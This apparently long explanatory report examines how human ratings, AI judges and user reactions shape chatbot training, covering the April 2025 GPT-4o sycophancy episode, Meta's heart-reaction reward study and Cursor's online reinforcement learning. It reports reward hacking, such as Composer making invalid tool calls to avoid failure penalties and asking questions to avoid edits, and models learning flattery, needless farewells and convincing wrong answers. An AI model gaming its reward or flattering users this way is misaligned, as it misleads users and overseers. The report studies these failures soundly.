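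*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared three such judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with people on the same items. The judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges also differed sharply from people on length and vagueness. On flattery, these general-purpose chatbots were further from human preferences than the much smaller reward models, so a judge that can discuss an answer doesn't necessarily prefer the same answers as people.

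The flattery in these tests was rather obvious. One rewritten answer told the user "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and praised the "insightful question". People may have recognized the tactic and discounted it, as Friestad and Wright would expect. The praise was also meant for somebody else. In most of the tests, including the one quoted here, people had to justify their choices in writing, which should make them more careful than a hurried annotator. Subtler flattery or busier raters might narrow the gap between people and AI judges. The AI judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

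The criteria an AI judge applies can themselves introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspected that a judge asked to value supportiveness or social harmony might reward agreement with users who are wrong. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause this problem from a set of 3,602 derived from real chatbot conversations. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with grading criteria that emphasized a value and compared it with a model trained on criteria that suppressed it.

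After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the emphasized values. Values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The 2.95-point increase is modest, and the choice of values makes it closer to a worst case than an average. But it could occur even if no rater enjoyed flattery, because the criteria turned "be supportive" into something close to "agree".

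AI judges can do much better when developers ask them a narrower question. To grade agreement in their study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave an AI judge detailed definitions and worked examples, and had it first assess whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 answers that three of the researchers had also labeled, the judge matched the human majority 92% of the time. The study used a different model and task from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, so the two results don't show how much the instructions helped. They show that one judge can favor flattery when asked which answer is better, and that another can identify unwarranted agreement quite reliably when asked to look for it.

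## Where do human verdicts enter production training?

Human judgment shapes training even when an AI judge rates every answer, because people write the judge's criteria. People also write example answers, compare the policy's answers, react to the finished product and test new models before release. These contributions differ in how much opportunity they give training to exploit human mistakes. A policy that is repeatedly updated on users' verdicts on its own answers can learn which answers users approve of, while one trained against a fixed reward model learns which answers score well with a model that imitates its raters. Tests before release don't update the model, but they help decide whether the public gets that model or another one.

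| What people do | How it affects the policy | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Write demonstrations | The policy imitates them | It copies the writers' mistakes |
| Compare answers | The policy trains against a frozen model of their choices | Reward-model error, plus any rater error the model has copied |
| Write criteria for an AI judge | The policy trains against the judge | The judge's errors and gaps in the criteria |
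| React in the product | The policy trains on the reactions directly, or on a frozen model of them | Rater error, plus mistakes in turning reactions into a score |
| Try out candidates, including in A/B tests | Their verdict selects a finished model once | Rater error, through weak selection |

(An A/B test gives different users different versions and compares how they react.)

Production training starts with demonstrations, which the policy learns to imitate. Imitating people gives it no reason to become more convincing than they are. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT, says that this stage uses ideal responses from humans or existing models. A response from an existing model may contain habits that model learned from its own raters.

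### From one collection to weekly batches

InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that later supplied Gao and colleagues' gold model, is an example of the early arrangement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired 40 contractors through a screening test. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers for about 33,000. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

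Most of the human comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from policies trained only to imitate demonstrations, so the reward model was trained on few answers like those that reinforcement learning would produce.

Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. The policy had evidently learned more than the quirks of 40 people, although new contractors doing the same job could still make the same mistakes as the original ones. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can check these answers against the prompt, so the improvement is consistent with feedback working best on mistakes that raters can catch, though the demonstrations may account for part of it.

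Anthropic soon began to collect feedback on answers from the policies it was training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. They gathered the comparisons in three stages:

| Source of the answers | Comparisons for helpfulness | Comparisons for harmlessness |
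|---|---|---|
| A model before any training on feedback | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies after reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

In the last stage, which took about five weeks, Anthropic replaced the policies roughly once a week.

Meta did this on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, which Meta collected in weekly batches while training five successive versions of its chatbot. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of the latest versions' answers to keep the reward model accurate on them. For the first four versions, the policy learned to imitate whichever of several answers the reward model scored highest. Meta then added a reinforcement learning algorithm.

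*Llama 2* also claims that, all else being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the policy. In story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, training with more accurate judges often produced worse policies, which is a reason to doubt that claim.

### What fresh labels correct

Bai and colleagues noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They attributed this to a lack of data, since few answers in the original comparisons were good enough to score that high. A policy trained for high scores produces such answers, so they asked crowdworkers to compare that policy's answers, added the results to the old data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They also kept several versions of the policy running at once, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, which would have given the crowdworkers less variety to judge.

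To test whether comparisons from the later stages helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings. One policy's reward model learned from 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers, and the other's learned from about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. Since the number of comparisons was the same, the benefit came from the choice of which answers to label.

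But crowdworkers both supplied the labels and judged the result, so the experiment shows that fresh labels helped the policy satisfy crowdworkers. It can't show that the policy exploited their mistakes any less. The rental example suggests that it didn't, because fresh labels corrected the score for the stock phrases but confirmed the score for the fake statute. Ten times as many labels would not have helped, because a label contains no information about true quality that the rater missed.

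In its project, for example, Anthropic told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to choose honest answers, but didn't expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues remark that a dead link is probably one of the easiest lies to expose. A rater who doesn't click on links in the first week probably won't in the fifth, and each new batch then trains the reward model to favor links, whether or not they work.

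It isn't always obvious which error is responsible. In one of the reward model's worst failures, the prompt asked how American presidential elections work, and the reward model strongly preferred a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors to an admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suspect that it failed because researchers had written the replies, while all its training data came from models. If so, crowdworkers might notice the mistake, and having them label more answers like this one would solve the problem. If they didn't know the number of electors, their labels would make the problem worse. Finding out would require showing them the same pair.

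Checking one reward model against another doesn't settle this. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimized a policy against one and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. The gap reveals errors specific to one reward model. A preference for dead links among the crowdworkers would raise both scores equally, because the same crowdworkers supplied both halves.

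New labels also become less informative as the policy improves, because raters increasingly choose between two good answers. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Meta asked annotators how strongly they preferred an answer. Its helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of their choices when they found one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. When two answers are close in quality, a confident tone or a tidy list may determine which one the rater picks.

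To reduce rater error, developers have to change what raters know or do. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such change for questions about images. Annotators compared answers from a pool of recent models, which Meta updated weekly, and could then correct mistakes in the answer they had chosen. Correcting an answer forces a rater to look for what is wrong with it. Meta kept corrections optional because requiring them would have reduced the number of comparisons it received.

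### Automatic checks and AI judges

A more recent design relies much less on human raters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, separates tasks by how easy they are to verify. Simple rules or test cases score the easy ones, such as a math problem with a known solution. For the others, DeepSeek has replaced conventional reward models, which output a single number, with an AI judge that applies written criteria, called a *rubric*.

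The policy is also the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write answers and to grade them. DeepSeek says this needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", because the model can apply its own reasoning to grading. Its description omits how many annotations that is, who wrote the criteria, and how the judge's grades compare with people's.

Persuasion doesn't affect automatic checks, since a compiler ignores a program's comments however confident they sound. But a check covers only what somebody thought to test, and the policy in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment learned to write wrong programs that passed the easy tests. Hurried raters influence the judge less than they influenced a reward model trained on a million of their choices, but the judge's own errors matter more. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built from the same pretrained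 network tend to overrate the same answers, and here the policy and the judge share every weight. The judge changes along with the policy, which makes it a moving target, but an update that makes the policy use some phrase more often might also make the judge score that phrase higher. Only the human annotations or an outside test would then reveal the problem. DeepSeek describes its own scoring as "highly robust".

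The finished model doesn't train directly on any of these scores. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialists, each for its own domain, and then has one model learn from all of them. The student writes answers, and training reduces

$$\sum_i w_i \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. This sum falls as the student's probabilities come to match the specialists'. It contains no measure of quality, so the student has no new score to exploit, but it will also copy whatever a specialist learned by exploiting an earlier one.

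Criteria can be narrower than "which answer is better". *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), on a small model for tasks that involve tools, describes rubrics that grade each turn. The criteria include whether a tool call was accurate and how much the turn's new information helped to complete the task. Repeated mistakes lower the score. Whoever writes such a rubric makes a human judgment once, and the judge then applies it to every turn in training. A poor criterion can therefore do more damage than a poor rater, whose mistakes affect only the pairs they label.

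OpenAI combines many reward signals. According to its 2025 account, they are meant to capture whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The company says that each signal "has its quirks" and that their relative weights shape the result. Setting those weights is also a human verdict, though not on any single answer. The account doesn't give the weights or specify which signals come from people, AI judges or automatic checks, so outsiders can't tell whether a policy gets more reward for correct answers or for answers users like. In the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another signal.

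Meta's published accounts have become vaguer over time. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their data, notes that Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. For Llama 3, the company said it had improved the quantity and quality of its data, most of which now came from models. For Llama 4, the survey found only a general remark about classifiers that pick out high-quality prompts and responses. A count wouldn't reveal what mistakes the raters made, but outsiders can't say which failure to look for first without knowing who compared the answers, under what conditions, and how much weight the comparisons had in training.

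Some models also combine feedback from several companies. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its coding model Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, so Composer started with any habits that Moonshot's training had left. Cursor says it also improved how the model communicates, which existing benchmarks don't capture well.

### Products that update within hours

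Users of a popular product provide free verdicts that developers would otherwise have to buy. Cursor uses these verdicts to train directly on people's behavior.

One of its models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with a key press. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

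$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should therefore make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things.

The training method needs reactions to suggestions from the current model, so after every update Cursor releases the new version to users and collects new reactions. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million per cycle, which is about twenty times the number of comparisons Meta collected for all versions of Llama 2. Most of these requests carry less information than a considered comparison, and many lead to no suggestion.

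| System | Who judges | Interval between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Crowdworkers | About a week |
| Llama 2 | Paid annotators | Weekly batches of labels, five versions of the policy |
| Composer | Users | As little as five hours |
| Tab | Users | 1.5 to 2 hours |

According to Jain, most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labelers, and release a new model every few months.

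Training directly on users' verdicts leaves the policy no reward model whose flaws it could exploit. The obvious risk is that users accept code that looks right but isn't. Cursor's first results show little sign that Tab learned to win more acceptances this way. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of programming, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Nearly all the improvement came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. The figures don't show whether the accepted code was correct, before or after the change.

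Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards, updates the weights, and releases the new version if tests show no significant decline. Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated programming environments, because a computer is much easier to simulate than its user.

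Composer learned to exploit two weaknesses in its reward, neither of which required fooling anyone. First, it could avoid being penalized for failure by making an invalid tool call. Tool calls are the commands the model uses to read files or run programs, and Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid one. To illustrate with invented numbers, if success earns +1 and failure −1, a model with a 20% chance of completing a task averages −0.6 by trying and 0 by making an invalid call. With these rewards, the invalid call is better whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Second, it could avoid being penalized for risky edits by asking a clarifying question instead, so it edited less and less.

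Of the two errors, this was the one in the training reward, which misrepresented the users' sound verdict. A handwritten rule for turning clicks into numbers can be wrong, so removing the reward model doesn't rule out this kind of error. Fresh data arrived every few hours but didn't help, because each batch went through the same faulty rule. The problem ended only when Cursor's engineers changed the rule.

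Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get work done are less forgiving. Users' complaints then turn an attempted exploit into a kind of bug report. This is convincing for broken tool calls, which leave the user with nothing, but users don't complain about an exploit they like.

Some user signals are better evidence of good code than others. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, edits that stayed in the user's code increased by 2.28%, and messages that expressed dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%. Keeping an edit is better evidence than accepting it, since the user has had some time to run the program. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, while a hidden mistake may take weeks to cause trouble. A drop in complaints is weaker evidence, because a coding assistant that hides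 its errors, like the one in Lang and colleagues' example, would also get fewer complaints. Cursor expects future feedback to come less often and to concern complete results, which would give users more to judge but could also give them more work to check.

### Release tests as selection

Before releasing a model to the public, developers compare it with alternatives. In 2025, OpenAI described four kinds of evaluation. Automated tests measured abilities such as math and coding, and safety tests covered dangerous requests. Experienced staff talked with the model to see whether anything felt wrong. A small share of users then tried it in an A/B test, and the company looked at their thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and product use.

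Staff tests and A/B tests can catch much of what a flawed reward model lets through. A policy that answered in stock phrases would annoy the staff and fail the A/B test. Persuasive answers have a better chance of passing, especially in the A/B test, where users who like a wrong answer count in its favor. The staff have more time and know what the company wants, so their verdicts should be closer to true quality, but they see far fewer conversations. When the two groups disagreed about the April 2025 update, OpenAI followed the users.

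A frozen model that predicts people's reactions can also act as the gate. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Meta's model of heart reactions to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The model's scores had predicted users' reactions well for earlier chatbots that had not trained directly on such reactions. The same gate would be much weaker for a policy trained on the score, because the policy may have raised its score by exploiting the model's errors.

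Choosing among finished models is a kind of best-of-$n$ sampling with a very small $n$. Suppose candidates' approval rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, with half the variance due to accuracy and half to persuasiveness. If the differences are independent and normally distributed, the best of four candidates is on average 1.03 points above the mean, and about half of that lead comes from persuasiveness. Reinforcement learning can have a much larger effect.

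However, the gains from selection add up over repeated releases. If each release is the best of four variations on the previous one, approval rises by about 5.1 points over five releases, of which about 2.6 come from persuasiveness. Choosing once among the same total of 20 candidates would gain only 1.87 points. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did release five major updates to GPT-4o within its first year in ChatGPT, all of them concerned with personality and helpfulness. A company that trained only on automatic checks could still end up with a more persuasive model if it kept releasing whichever version users liked best.

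## What happened when companies trained chatbots on users' reactions?

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly on users' reactions, and relied on users' reactions again when deciding to release it. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

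That July, researchers at Meta published a study in which they trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions and tested it on real users. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, so the two company cases are better evidence of what real people reward.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but it doesn't describe that signal.

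An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose a candid answer earns 0.20 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. The last column shows the effect of fully optimizing the policy with $\beta = 0.05$ on the odds of the candid answer relative to the flattering one.

| Changes included | Lead of the candid answer | Odds of the candid answer multiplied by |
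|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 55 |
| Any one | 0.12 | 11 |
| Any two | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| All three | −0.04 | 0.45 |

Developers who tested each change alone would find that training still strongly favored candor. Only the full combination makes flattery the better strategy.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the version of ChatGPT it released. Engineers built many candidates and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Of these, a version employees called HH did best in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

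The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. HH generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behavior, but none of the release checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched HH because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but people at the company were evidently discussing sycophancy by name before the launch.

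The A/B test was a poor check on the training because such tests partly count thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates by such tests implicitly optimizes models to keep people coming back. HH's users returned daily at a higher rate, which fits that argument, though a more useful chatbot would also bring people back.

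### Was it the users' error?

The A/B test is the best evidence that the update exploited rater error, because new users preferred the updated model. If training had only found flaws in a learned model of thumbs-up ratings, those users should have disliked the updated model, as Stiennon and colleagues' raters disliked the begging summaries.

This evidence is indirect, because HH differed from its predecessor in other ways. Engineers had also tried to make the candidates better at science and coding, and users may have liked those improvements despite the flattery. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed whether it trained a reward model on the ratings. If it did, that model may have exaggerated users' taste for praise.

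The public reaction can be consistent with the A/B test, because a thumbs-up rates a single answer and the complaints were about a pattern. Users complained immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Someone who hears that her business plan is brilliant may believe it until she sees the same chatbot praise soggy cereal, and by then she has already rated the answer. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical.

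OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, fits this reading. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

It is less certain that the new thumbs-up signal was the main cause. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an "early assessment" and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. The company has not published a comparison with a version trained without the signal. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated concluded more firmly that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

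The late-March version that OpenAI restored in place of the April update was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in math, science and coding. So the signal added in April can't explain all of the sycophancy.

Users also influenced GPT-4o's training by choosing between answers. *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Mint, cites people involved in the training who said that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their own questions. OpenAI used those choices to train updates. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, published the view that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. The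 stronger preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found among Chatbot Arena users is consistent with that view, but the view hasn't been properly tested.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but didn't explain the change. The company still tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH did well on daily return, so that measure would not have stopped the April update.

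Three days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the developers of the company's next model had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, sycophancy fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

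These are large improvements by the company's own measure. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the same grader produced the training signal and the test results. If the same grader did both, the model may have learned to avoid what the grader flags as flattery, and subtler flattery could remain. OpenAI also still used users' preferences in the new product. It continuously trained the router, which decides whether the fast or the reasoning model answers, partly on how often users preferred the responses.

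OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5, but many users objected so strongly that it soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o in February 2026. By then, according to Mint, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it on a given day.

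The same journalists found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases show why a user's approval in the moment is a poor standard for judging such conversations, but they don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises. The April update alone can't account for them, because it was in use for only a few days.

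Some newer tests focus on mental health instead. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The research organization Transluce tested 77 model variants from several companies in over 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. It found that newer models respond much better when the crisis is obvious but sometimes still respond poorly in less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. Neither test measures how readily a model agrees with ordinary users when they make everyday mistakes.

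### Meta's model of heart reactions

In Meta's study, Han and colleagues published their reward weights and the results of their live tests. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of messages, most often in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

The team trained a reward model on one million examples to predict how likely a message was to get a heart. They oversampled messages with hearts so that these made up 10% of the data. When the model compared a later message that had a heart with one that didn't, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals because users seldom give refusals a heart.

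The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts correlated more strongly with retention. When the rate of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up ratings. This is only a correlation, since people who already like a chatbot both give hearts and come back.

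The reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts to ten earlier chatbots in live use, none of which had been optimized for hearts. To test the effect of optimizing for hearts, the team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version then answered about a million prompts from real users.

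| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart model's average score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains in the live test are based on few clicks. A rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,280 for the aggressive version. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if all prompts were independent, even though one user may send many.

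Adding hearts to the reward also reduced the influence of the other goals, much as OpenAI believes happened to its primary signal. The weight on helpfulness stayed at 0.7, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54% in the aggressive version. The helpfulness score dropped by 0.25 points, a noticeable but not dramatic decline. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer in roughly 56% of comparisons.

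### Did the farewells earn hearts?

The aggressive version learned to say goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered with repeated farewells. Han and colleagues saw no repeated farewells in the moderate version and listed it as free of visible reward hacking. But in one of their examples of its high-scoring answers, the user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day.

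In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message. People often give a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, and by then the chatbot is usually saying goodbye. The heart may be for the whole conversation, but the data attach it to the last message. The data also contain only one answer to each prompt, so the reward model gets no evidence of whether a different answer at that point would have earned the heart too.

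The team checked whether a reward model can learn from such single reactions. It took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair and labeled it as accepted or rejected. The resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. However, those labels came from people who had compared the two answers, so the check doesn't cover a heart that someone gives for the nine messages before the farewell.

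If a user doesn't respond to a needless farewell with a heart, the farewell exploits reward-model error, which new data would correct. If the user does respond with a heart, the reward model's prediction was right, and the chatbot would keep ending conversations too early even after retraining. The second case is technically rater error, but the user may not have misjudged anything. She may have meant the heart as a polite goodbye, while Meta treated it as a rating.

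Han and colleagues don't report how many hearts the farewells received, so their effect on the 28% gain can only be estimated. The share of answers containing "bye" rose by about 2.1 percentage points in the aggressive version. If the additional farewells earned hearts at twice the average rate, as in the training data, they contributed about 2 points of the gain. If they earned none and replaced average answers, they reduced the gain by about 2 points. To explain the whole gain, they would have needed to earn hearts at more than 14 times the average rate.

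This estimate misses farewells that don't contain the word "bye". Both optimized versions ended their answers with a question about half as often as the baseline, so they probably closed conversations in other ways too. Counting the hearts on all answers that closed a conversation in the live test would show how much of the gain came from them.

The heart model's average score rose by about 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Reward-model error could explain the smaller live gains, but both predictions lie within the confidence intervals, and the oversampling makes the scales only roughly comparable. The farewells to gibberish probably reflect reward-model error, but the totals don't show that such errors were common.

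Most of the gain probably came from a warmer tone. The researchers found the optimized answers more positive and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks but almost no change in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was largely right about what users would reward, so any remaining error comes from what hearts don't measure. A warm answer may be better for someone who wants cheerful company, but warmth can also earn a heart for a wrong answer to a factual question. The study doesn't report whether accuracy changed.

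One of the published examples is harder to judge. A user says their day is going badly, and both versions offer to listen. The baseline ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The higher-scoring answer ends with reassurance and a list of resources, and Han and colleagues explain that an answer without a follow-up question is more likely to get a heart. A question that gets an unhappy person to talk may be more useful, but someone already typing a reply has little reason to stop and press the heart.

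## How can developers tell the two failures apart, and which remedies fit each?

Han and colleagues' results don't show whether the needless farewells earned hearts from users or only high scores from the heart model. Developers can answer questions like this by scoring the same answers with each of the three rewards that Wen and colleagues distinguish.

### The three-way test

Developers draw a sample of prompts and collect two answers to each, one from the policy before training and one from the policy after it. The reward model scores all the answers. Fresh raters from the usual pool then judge them under the usual time limit, without knowing which policy produced which answer. Experts also judge them, with as much time as they want and access to anything that would expose a mistake, such as a legal database or a full set of tests for a program. If every score is a share of wins against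 the same reference answer, the developers can directly compare how much each score changed after training.

| Reward model's score | Usual raters' verdict | Experts' verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | The answers improved |
| Up | Flat or down | Flat or down | The policy exploited reward-model error |
| Up | Up | Flat or down | The policy exploited rater error that the reward model shares |
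| Up | Flat or down | Up | The answers improved in ways the usual raters miss or dislike |

The pattern in the last row can occur when training rewards something the usual raters undervalue, for example when expert-written criteria favor correct but tedious caveats.

When the policy has exploited both the reward model and the raters, checking only whether each score rose or fell can miss one of the errors. Suppose all three scores are 0.50 before training. Afterwards the reward model's is 0.80, the usual raters' is still 0.50 and the experts' is 0.30. This looks like the second row, but only 0.30 of the new 0.50 gap between training reward and true quality is reward-model error. The other 0.20 is rater error, because the raters failed to notice that the answers had become worse. Developers should therefore calculate the size of both errors.

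Small samples make those differences unreliable. If raters approve about half the answers, the measured change has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points with 250 verdicts on each policy. Reliably detecting a change of 5 points takes about 1,600 verdicts on each, which is affordable with ordinary raters but very expensive with experts.

A policy can also look more persuasive only because it has become more accurate. Suppose it gets 50 problems wrong before training. In 25 of its answers the mistakes are obvious, and raters approve 20% of those 25. They approve 60% of the other 25. If training teaches the policy to solve the first 25 problems, the approval rate for wrong answers rises from 40% to 60%, even though no wrong answer has become more convincing. This is why Wen and colleagues counted only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

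### Where the test can mislead

The experts may be misled by the same answers as the raters, in which case the test would wrongly indicate a real improvement. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples themselves are people too, and may wrongly conclude that the model has improved. Experts can reduce the risk by writing down their own answer before they read the policy's, and by relying on checks that wording can't influence, such as looking up a statute, rather than on whether an explanation sounds right.

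Some tasks have no correct answer for experts to find. A literary critic's opinion of a poem isn't obviously better than that of the person who asked for it. For such tasks, developers have to choose a standard, such as what users think of a conversation a month later, and their choice can affect the diagnosis.

A random sample of conversations can also miss harm to a small group, such as the susceptible 2% in Williams and colleagues' simulation. Developers need to run the test separately on groups that the policy can recognize.

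Because experts are expensive, a detector that reads the policy's internal activations would be an attractive substitute. Wen and colleagues tried one that had worked on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Given one flawed and one sound output from that model, the detector ranked the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time. On their own policy, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, the detector did hardly better than guessing, even after they tried to improve it.

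### Training on correctness itself

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the same models on true quality. They rewarded an answer only if it was correct, and a program only if it passed every test. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the 250 problems in the main study.

Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators became more likely to accept wrong answers, but the increase was much smaller than after training on the flawed rewards. The control therefore rules out one explanation of the main result, that any reinforcement learning makes a model's mistakes more convincing.

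The control is harder to interpret for the questions than for the programs. Rewarding correct answers does not train the policy to improve its arguments, which remained unconvincing. Evaluators often chose "unsure", which the study counted as not approving. Some of the drop in misplaced approval may therefore come from poor arguments rather than honest ones. With the programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

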